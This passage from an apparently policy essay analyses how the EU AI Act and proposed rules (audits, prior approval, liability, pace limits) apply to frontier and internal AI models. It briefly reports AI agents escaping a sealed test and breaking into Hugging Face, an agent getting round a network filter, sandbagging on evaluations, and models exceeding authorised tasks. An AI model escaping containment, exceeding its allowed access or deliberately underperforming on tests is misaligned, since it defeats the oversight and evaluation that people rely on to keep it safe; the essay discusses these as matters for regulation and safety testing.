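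The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but does not let a recital override them. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a loosely worded passage in another recital that would widen the research exemption. The rule also weakens any argument that relies on the word "always" in recital 97. A model with systemic risk must first be a general-purpose model, and Article 3(63) excludes models in pre-market research from that category, so a recital cannot put them back. Andrš's side has a stronger argument when it uses recital 97 only to explain what "placing on the market" means for a model in everyday use.

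### How much counts as research

The exclusions for research may be narrower than they look. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as applying only until a company first deploys a system, even if that deployment is internal and public release is months away. Article 2(6) has no such time limit, but scientific research must be the "sole purpose" of both developing and using the model. Few general-purpose models would meet that test, since companies train them to do many things.

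The Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is not exempt once the system is in service, but it defines neither term. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which treats work with less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific research and separates it from work aimed at developing a product or a production process. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt a small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw, but not a system that improves a company's training methods or helps it use its chips more efficiently.

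The comparison is useful but far from conclusive. Nobody has defined the equivalent of a tonne for AI, and some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists who publish models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may come under the Act, although it is meant not to interfere with research. A university group could therefore have duties for a modest model it shares with colleagues, even though a company has none for a far stronger model it uses only internally.

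### Four cases

Suppose first that a developer trains a model for research and never releases it, as OpenAI did. According to Huijts, the Act does not apply. Pistillo's reading leads to the same result while the developer only tests the model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it is a poor fit for agents that reached the real world by escaping from a sealed environment. The answer could change if OpenAI's staff had also relied on the model for ordinary work, though the description "research prototype" suggests that they had not. The incident that revived this debate is therefore one of the hardest for Andrš's side to bring under the Act.

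If an internal model helps to build a released one, the AI Office can learn about the internal model through the released one. Article 55 covers the released model on any reading, and the provider must assess the risks that arise from that model's development. Under the Code, a signatory's report on a model must also describe how the signatory plans to develop that model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. On Huijts's reading, however, the AI Office cannot require the company to test the internal model or protect it against theft.

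Pistillo's reading would allow that. Improving a commercial model looks like product-oriented research, so Article 2(6) does not exempt the internal model, and it is hard to call a model inessential if the company could not have built its product without it. But a developer puts a system into service for its own use only if it uses the system "in the Union", and Pistillo concedes that nobody knows how courts will interpret those words. If engineers in a Paris office use the internal model, the condition is probably met. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, the developer has a good argument that the Act does not apply. An American company could therefore keep its strongest internal model outside the Act by denying its European staff access.

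The Act most clearly covers an unreleased model when it runs customer service. A developer that uses such a model to answer European customers is providing them with a service, and decisions about refunds or contracts affect their rights. The model therefore counts as placed on the market, even though nobody outside the company can download it or reach it through an API. This is compatible with Huijts's view, since the model is no longer in research. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the customer-service system. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only sorts messages for human staff, because sorting may not be essential to the service. If the Commission's answers of 2024 are right, the Act would cover a model with systemic risk even if sorting is not essential.

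Finally, suppose that an unreleased model on servers in California escapes from a test and disables a Spanish manufacturer's computers. Being based outside the Union does not exempt the developer, but damage in the Union does not trigger the duties, and this developer has not supplied the model to anyone there. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a company whose European staff use a research result that an internal system produced abroad. It would be a stretch to say that the manufacturer used the model's output by being attacked, and the provision concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds providers of models.

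The manufacturer would probably have to rely on criminal law and claims for damages. The AI Office could question the developer about any other model it sells in Europe, but it would have no clear power over the model that caused the harm. A model could therefore cause the kind of large-scale damage that the Act defines as a systemic risk and still not be covered by it.

### What guidelines could settle

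The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty within months by revising its guidelines. It could state when testing ends and internal use begins, for instance when staff outside the research team start to depend on a model for ordinary work. It could explain which internal processes are "essential", and confirm that using one model to improve a commercial one is product-oriented research. It could also clarify when an internal version counts as the same model as a released one. If a developer gives a commercial model some extra training and uses the result only in its laboratory, there is a strong case for treating both as one model, with the duties that already apply. It would be harder to cover a model trained from scratch this way.

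The Court of Justice would have to decide whether a company that uses its own model inside its own system has placed that model on the market. The question could reach the Court if the Commission demanded access to an internal model, the developer refused, and the Commission fined it. The Court might accept recital 97 as an explanation of "placing on the market", or hold that lawmakers deliberately left internal use of models out of Article 2(1)(a). I expect the Court would be more likely to accept the recital's explanation for a model that serves customers than for one that only researchers use.

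Only an amendment would securely cover a research model still under test, or one that runs entirely abroad. Adding the internal use of general-purpose models to Article 2(1)(a) would cover use by a developer's staff in Paris, but legislators would also have to narrow the testing exclusion to reach a case like the Hugging Face incident. For a model that nobody in Europe uses, they would need a different trigger, such as the developer's sale of other models in the Union. A legislature can address internal use directly, as California did in Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models.

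## New obligations that have been proposed

An amendment on internal models would apply the duties of Article 55 to more models. Other proposals would create new kinds of duties. Developers might have to let outsiders check their claims, wait for permission before training or releasing a model, pay for damage more often, or slow down. None of these ideas is before Parliament and the Council as a bill, and their supporters have mostly described aims rather than drafted legal text, so the table fills some gaps with what a law would probably need.

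| | Verification | Prior approval | Liability | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Let outsiders check claims about computing power and test results | Wait for an authority's consent | Compensate those whom AI harms | Train or release no faster than the law allows |
| Who bears it | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers, perhaps also companies that use their models | Every frontier developer within the lawmaker's reach |
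| Trigger | A yearly date or a new release | A planned release, or a training run above a set size | Damage | A threshold of computation or capability |
| Evidence | Chip and cloud records, test logs, access to the model | A safety case with test results | Proof of damage and its cause, eased by presumptions | Records of computation, tests of capability |
| Sanction | Fines | No lawful release, and fines | Damages awarded by a court | Fines or an order to stop |
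| Nearest present duty | Answering the Commission's requests and opening a model to its evaluation | Notifying large training runs; under the Code, reporting on each release | The revised Product Liability Directive | None |

### Checking what developers declare

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. Uuk reports that the signatories of November's open letter on AI safety consider this inadequate, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. The EU can hire people and buy equipment for this without a new law, but it would need a further rule to make developers undergo checks at fixed intervals, even if the AI Office had not asked them anything.

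Computing power is the easier of the two to check, because an auditor can estimate it in two independent ways. The rule of thumb 6 × N × D starts from the size of the model and its training data. The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C ≈ n × v × u × t

where n is the number of chips, v the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. For 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of it for 50 days, this gives

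(2 × 10^4) × 10^15 × 0.4 × (4.32 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25

Suppose the developer had declared 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for the stricter tier. An auditor with the cloud bills would see that this accounted for only a quarter of the chips' time and would ask how the rest was used. It may have legitimately gone to failed runs or work for customers, so the auditor also needs logs showing which job ran when. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from a European think tank, recommends that Europe develop tools for this kind of check, including hardware tracking and logs that reveal any later changes to them, and offer the tools to other countries as a trusted third party.

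Test results are harder to verify. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. METR warned that its tests could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and that it had limited access to the information it needed to interpret the results. Outside evaluators can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but they cannot inspect its parameters or internal activity. Requiring developers to accept auditors would therefore achieve little if those auditors had no more access than paying customers.

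Public bodies have trouble even getting access to models for testing. ENISA had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, whose distribution abroad the American government had restricted, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

Illinois has already passed a law, Senate Bill 315, that requires annual outside audits from 2028. The letter's signatories want public capacity, whereas a company can meet an audit requirement by hiring a private firm. An annual audit is also slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. It is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures than whether its next model is dangerous.

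The Commission may already demand documents, evaluate any model in the stricter tier and fine a company for misleading answers, so it is fair to ask why the EU needs new obligations. But those powers work only where the AI Office picks a company and has staff to spare, and a safety unit of about 40 cannot check every company routinely. Under a standing duty, the developer would pay for the check and know to expect it. The Code partly achieves this by committing signatories to use outside evaluators, but it excuses a signatory that has searched early and found nobody qualified.

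An audit's reliability depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. The German payments company Wirecard, which paid its own auditor, passed its audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that EUR 1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. If the EU adopted an audit duty, it would be better for the AI Office to choose the auditor and for the developer to pay.

### Permission before release or training

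Few people in Europe ask for a requirement that AI systems be approved before release, but some prominent politicians support something close to it. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Axel Voss called in October for mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, as part of an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A month earlier, 22 leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. They want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The signatories include Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of eight member states, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

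A duty to test is much weaker than a duty to obtain approval, because a company can release a model after a bad result unless the law also gives someone the power to refuse. Hungary comes closest to proposing such a power, with its proposed team of experts who could slow or stop a company's work. Calea Europeană reports that Hungary wants these experts vetted and security-cleared in advance, which would presumably let them enter a laboratory at short notice.

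Four hundred scientists from 34 countries, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October for requirements that fall between testing and approval. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) describes their plan, under which a new body would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious incidents. Models that cross certain limits would at first have to stay cut off from outside networks, under independent supervision. The plan addresses the kind of failure that occurred in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

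Many safety researchers think an authority with the power to refuse approval should base its decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. EU law already works similarly for offshore oil and gas. Under a 2013 directive, the operator has to make its argument in a report on major hazards, which the authority checks for flaws. The operator may not start production until the authority has accepted the report.

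For a frontier model, the top claim might be that releasing it will not noticeably help criminals break into hospital networks. The developer could support this with hacking test results showing that the model lacks the skill, and reasons to believe that it did not underperform on the tests. If the model has the skill, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work, with evidence from testers who spent weeks attacking them. Each step depends on the one below it. If the testers had only two days, the claim about safeguards is weak, and so is the claim about hospitals.

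The Code of Practice already contains much of what prior approval would require. A signatory's report on a new model must justify its view that the systemic risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the signatory doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree, and a provider outside the Code can show compliance in some other way. If the AI Office is undecided at present, the model goes on sale and officials must justify restricting it, whereas prior approval would keep it off the market until they were satisfied.

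Companies must already notify the Commission of a training run that will exceed 10^25 operations. Under a pre-training approval rule, they would have to apply for permission instead. Legislators would need to set a higher threshold, since 10^25 now covers models far behind the frontier. They would also have to accept weaker evidence, because a model cannot be tested before it is trained. The company could submit only forecasts from smaller models and its plans for security and containment.

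The most serious difficulty is that officials may not know how to judge the documents they receive. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* calls safe AI "an unsolved scientific problem". Engineers reviewing an oil platform have decades of data on how steel and valves fail, but there is no comparable record for models that detect when someone is testing them. An approval office might therefore accept every well-written document or reject everything.

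Supporters can answer that the same ignorance exists under present law, where the developer alone decides, and that the party with the most information and the most to gain should carry the burden of proof. That seems right for risks that tests can measure, such as skill at hacking, but less convincing for loss of control, where an official might be unable to say yes or no even after reading a thorough safety case. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. According to Infostart, he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering errors. Even on his view a containment standard would be useful, because such standards prevent engineering errors, but he gives no reason to hold back releases in general.

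### Who pays for the damage

Liability rules let a developer release what it likes but make it pay if its product causes harm. The EU will have part of this approach from 9 December 2026, when the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) takes effect for new products. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even if customers use it only through the cloud. A manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that supplies a defective component, which could include a general-purpose model, is also liable.

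The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or a causal link would be excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that it is likely.

Several of its limits matter for frontier AI:

- Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and loss of property or data that they do not use purely for work.
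- A manufacturer escapes liability for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service.
- It also escapes if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

Hugging Face therefore could not have used the directive after the July break-in, even if the new rules had already applied. It is a company, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never released. The scientific-knowledge defence is also awkward, because it becomes easier to plead when people understand less about the model.

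The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered claims by companies and other kinds of loss, wherever national law allowed a claim based on fault. If an AI agent had wiped a firm's customer records, the firm would have had to show that the developer breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did, and that the agent's action caused the loss. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the agent's behaviour, which is the hardest link to prove, and the developer could have tried to rebut that presumption.

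Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" in the Council and did not expect an agreement, Soares reports. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that fines punish companies but do not compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system acts on its own.

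Benifei and three other members want the EU to close what they call legislative gaps, according to Boursorama. They regret that the EU gave up liability obligations for AI providers, and complain that the AI Act leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments during research and testing. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disputes the complaint about testing, saying the Act can apply to any provider from the test phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This is a much wider reading of the Act than Huijts's. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), also names Voss and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak among the members concerned about such gaps. The centrist majority that supports von der Leyen is divided on liability, as the title of Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash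 over AI liability rules*, indicates.

Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would help less than its supporters suggest. Its disclosure orders applied only to high-risk systems, and for other systems the presumption applied only if a court found the proof excessively difficult. A general-purpose agent that escapes from a test may not count as high-risk under the Act. The victim would also need to identify a duty that the developer had breached, and the uncertainty about internal models would make this harder. A new text would have to mention frontier models expressly.

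The effect of easier proof on a developer's choices is simple to work out. Its expected yearly bill is roughly

L = p × s × min(D, W)

where p is the yearly chance of an accident, s the chance that the victims win, D the damage and W the most the company can pay, including insurance. Take a 5% chance of damage worth EUR 200 million. The expected harm is EUR 10 million a year, but if victims win one case in ten, the developer expects to pay only EUR 1 million. A safeguard that costs EUR 3 million and removes the risk looks like a waste of money. If presumptions raise the victims' chances to one in two, the expected bill is EUR 5 million and the safeguard pays for itself.

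Liability works well for damage a company can pay for, such as broken computer systems, but the formula also shows that it works poorly for catastrophes. If an accident causes EUR 500 billion of damage and the company can pay only EUR 50 billion, the company bears at most a tenth of the loss, even if every victim wins in court.

Opponents have a reasonable case for waiting. The revised directive is only just taking effect, no court has applied it to a frontier model, and more rules would add uncertainty for European developers who already trail their competitors. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more regulation. But waiting will reveal nothing more about one part of the gap, because the directive's terms already exclude claims by companies whose systems an agent has damaged.

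### Slowing the frontier by law

A legal limit on pace would restrict how fast developers may train or release stronger models, even if each model passed its tests. Leading companies have talked of slowing down voluntarily, but hardly anyone in European politics has proposed a binding limit. The most far-reaching demand dates from October 2025, when more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outsmarts humans, until it is reliably safe and has public support (AFP, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). The German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would also bind the United States and China.

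A limit needs a measurable quantity, and computation is the obvious candidate. But if the law let the computation used in the largest training run double each year, and better algorithms tripled what developers got out of each operation over the same period (an illustrative figure), effective computation would grow sixfold. Lawmakers could limit capabilities instead, but the limit would then depend on tests whose results a model may be able to manipulate.

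If the EU acted alone, the limit would bind very few of the leading AI companies. The EU can regulate what happens on its territory and what companies sell there. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to CFG, and the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models because developing a successful European one would be so expensive. An EU limit on training would apply to European developers such as Mistral, while a limit on sales would keep a Californian model out of Europe without delaying its training.

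The EU could go further and bar a company from selling any model in Europe unless it kept to the limit everywhere. This would give the company a reason to comply, provided the European market was worth more to it than its lead over competitors. It would also provoke the US government. The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has said the United States will not let others regulate its companies so much that they cannot stay ahead of China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that laboratories in democratic countries cannot slow by more than America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

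Supporters of a limit therefore look to international bodies, but neither of the two proposed would have the power to set the pace of AI development. The Finnish-Norwegian initiative is a call for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compares the institution to the IAEA. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it.

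Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December he called the board urgent but would not confirm that it would be created, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports. November's open letter calls for the EU to back the board. A board that can only make recommendations is easier to set up than an inspectorate, but governments can ignore its advice.

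Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries that a few Silicon Valley companies will set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in making this argument, but a limit on growth would favour whoever is ahead when it starts.

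The diplomatic outlook is poor but has improved a little. Donald Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Since then the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, and von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with them, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Governments and companies also pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The EU could meanwhile pass a limit that takes effect only once the United States and China adopt an equivalent one. This limit would bind nobody at first, but it would spare European developers a burden their competitors do not share.

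### One release under each proposal

A hypothetical Californian company, Larkspur, trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe and America on 1 March 2027. In May, criminals bypass its safeguards and use it to hack a private clinic in Porto. They alter medical records, a patient receives the wrong dose and falls seriously ill, and the clinic loses EUR 4 million.

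Under present law, Larkspur notifies the Commission of the training run, tests Heron and reduces the risks it finds. If it has signed the Code, it also sends the AI Office its report, but does not wait for an answer. After the attack, Larkspur must report it as a serious incident, and the Commission can evaluate the model, demand better safeguards, restrict sales and impose a fine. The patient can sue under the revised Product Liability Directive, but has to show that Heron's safeguards were defective. The clinic must prove fault under ordinary Portuguese law.

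With independent verification, an auditor might have found trouble before May. Say Larkspur reported that Heron solved 2 of 40 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

so a patient criminal could expect to solve about 16 of the 40. Larkspur's figure was accurate and badly misleading. The auditor's report would have warned the AI Office, but Heron would have stayed on sale unless the office acted on it.

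Prior approval would have given that finding more weight, since Larkspur could not have sold Heron in Europe until it had strengthened the safeguards. The clinic might still have suffered, because an account in America, where Heron was on sale from March, would have served the criminals just as well. Approval in Europe therefore protects Porto only if Larkspur strengthens the safeguards in every market.

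A new liability law would have let the clinic demand Larkspur's test records and rely on a presumption that weak safeguards had contributed to the break-in. The law would not have changed the release date, but Larkspur's lawyers would have known about it in February and might have insisted on ten attempts per task.

An EU limit on pace would not have affected Heron's training in California and would at most have kept the model off the European market. If the United States had adopted the same limit, Larkspur might still have been waiting in May to start the training run.

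## Leaving safety to developers and their customers

Verification, prior approval, liability and limits on pace all assume that developers will take too little care unless a law makes them take more. Supporters of market choice doubt this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Developers know their own models better than any official does.
2. Customers, insurers and damage to a company's reputation punish developers of unsafe models.
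3. Companies can revise their own safety rules much faster than legislators can change a law.

If all three premises are true, further duties would add costs but little safety. The argument depends most on the second premise, because it is the only one about motive. Even a company that knows how dangerous its model is and can fix it needs a reason to do so.

### Who writes the rules

Under self-regulation, a company or industry writes its own rules, judges whether it has kept them and can drop them. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. Under direct regulation, a legislature or authority decides what companies must do, as with the AI Act's ban on social scoring. Under co-regulation, as with the Code of Practice, the law sets binding aims, companies help write the detail, and an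 authority can punish companies that miss the aims.

Officials like co-regulation because companies know more about the technology and the cost of complying. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* explains that drafting a code together brings out some of that knowledge. The Commission can then influence how companies interpret it. In October it published a study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which turns a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk into a detailed checklist.

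The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Its refusal changes only how it has to prove that it complies with the Act, whereas under self-regulation Meta would have had no further obligations.

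In the EU, leaving more to the market mostly means keeping co-regulation without adding to it. Pure self-regulation remains only where the Act may not apply, mainly for models that a company uses internally.

### What buyers can see

The first premise is largely true. A developer sees the training data, the failed tests and the early versions of a model, while outsiders usually see a finished product and a report. But this knowledge can influence buyers only if the developer shares it. Amodei admits that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

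A hospital that buys a coding assistant will know within days whether it writes working code, but it cannot find out whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, or whether it behaved better in tests than it does in use. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for the good one, so its owner has little reason to sell it. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards that buyers cannot see has similar trouble charging more for its model.

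Customers punish the failures they notice, such as leaks of their own data. Job applicants can also put pressure on developers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is an anecdote from Amodei, whose company benefits from it.

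Insurers could inspect a developer more closely than customers can and charge it more for poor safeguards, as they do for buildings with poor fire protection. But they need data on past losses to set prices, and hardly any exists for frontier models. One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An uninsured developer has more to lose from an accident, but it has no premium to reduce by improving its safeguards.

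### Harm to strangers and the pressure to race

Better information would not be enough, because much of the harm would fall on people who neither make nor buy the model. Economists call this an externality. Suppose a safeguard costs EUR 3 million and prevents expected damage of EUR 1 million to a developer's customers and EUR 9 million to other people. It is worth having, but even perfectly informed customers would not pay for it. Liability can shift only part of other people's losses to the developer.

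Competition adds a second problem. A developer that slows down bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit, as El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) points out. Suppose two equal developers compete in a market worth 10 units of profit. If both race or both slow down, each earns 5. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each developer that races also causes an expected loss of 2 for each of them, through accidents and lost trust in the industry.

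| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 3 in profit by racing and loses 2 from the added risk, for a net gain of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1 each, although each would have had 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the damage to the public. Counting it would make racing look even worse but wouldn't change either company's choice.

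A fine or damages bill of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice for a developer. A bill of 2, for example, would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 6 to 4. Customers could achieve the same by favouring the careful developer, if this reduced the extra profit from racing from 3 to less than 2.

An agreement can also work if the developers expect to meet again with each generation of models and can detect cheating. Say each values the next round at d times the present one, where d is between 0 and 1. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement gets 6 per round until its rival notices, and 1 per round once both are racing. If discovery takes k rounds, keeping the agreement pays when

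d^k ≥ 0.2

d has to be at least 0.2 if the rival notices a breach after one round, and about 0.67 if it takes four. Independent inspectors who report breaches quickly so make restraint easier to sustain. They help much less if a company believes that one victory will decide everything, because it then doesn't expect a later round in which its rival could respond.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which includes the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. This ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, so giving rivals evidence about accidents may restrain them more than cutting off their chips.

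Amodei himself made the point about incentives in January, warning that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it very hard to impose any restraint (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Still, the table exaggerates the pressure on a company with a comfortable lead, which can wait a few weeks without losing its place.

### Pledges and pauses

Good evidence supports the third premise, about speed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023 and that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) criticizes the Act more generally for lacking ways to track its effects and change course. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing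 AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests in practice and improves. He fears that detailed regulation might come too early and be badly designed, though waiting for mature research could take decades.

But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was in roughly the position of developer A. A binding duty would also have applied to its rivals, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn from it on its own.

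thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin raised this change, among others, and Amodei answered with a list of costly choices. They included delaying the Mythos model, filtering dangerous biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that in several cases it had little alternative.

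Later in 2026 both leading companies slowed some of their work without an order from any authority:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
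- After an agent got round a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India.
- OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.
- On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

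These are real sacrifices, and developers would not make them if they all always raced. Shelving a finished product is particularly good evidence for market choice. But most of the pauses followed accidents or security breaches, and OpenAI did not stop its tests when warning signs appeared in the weeks before the July break-in. Each company also decided how long its own pause lasted.

Outsiders cannot easily check voluntary commitments either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. It still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law. That risk is the best reason to believe in this voluntary pause. In the same prospectus,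 Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask it to stop. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his three steps:

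1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. A model that reaches a certain level of hacking skill, for example, would have to pass set tests before further development. Limits could also apply to computing power and to the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits with inspections.

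Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish their findings. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, but that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

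Constantin remarks that much of what Amodei wants has been EU law since August 2025. That is true of testing and incident reporting, but Article 55 does not require companies to host outside evaluators, and it may not cover internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face incident, because that failure arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells such evaluations, but its point about timing is sound. A voluntary scheme may give outsiders access during development, which the AI Office has no clear power to demand.

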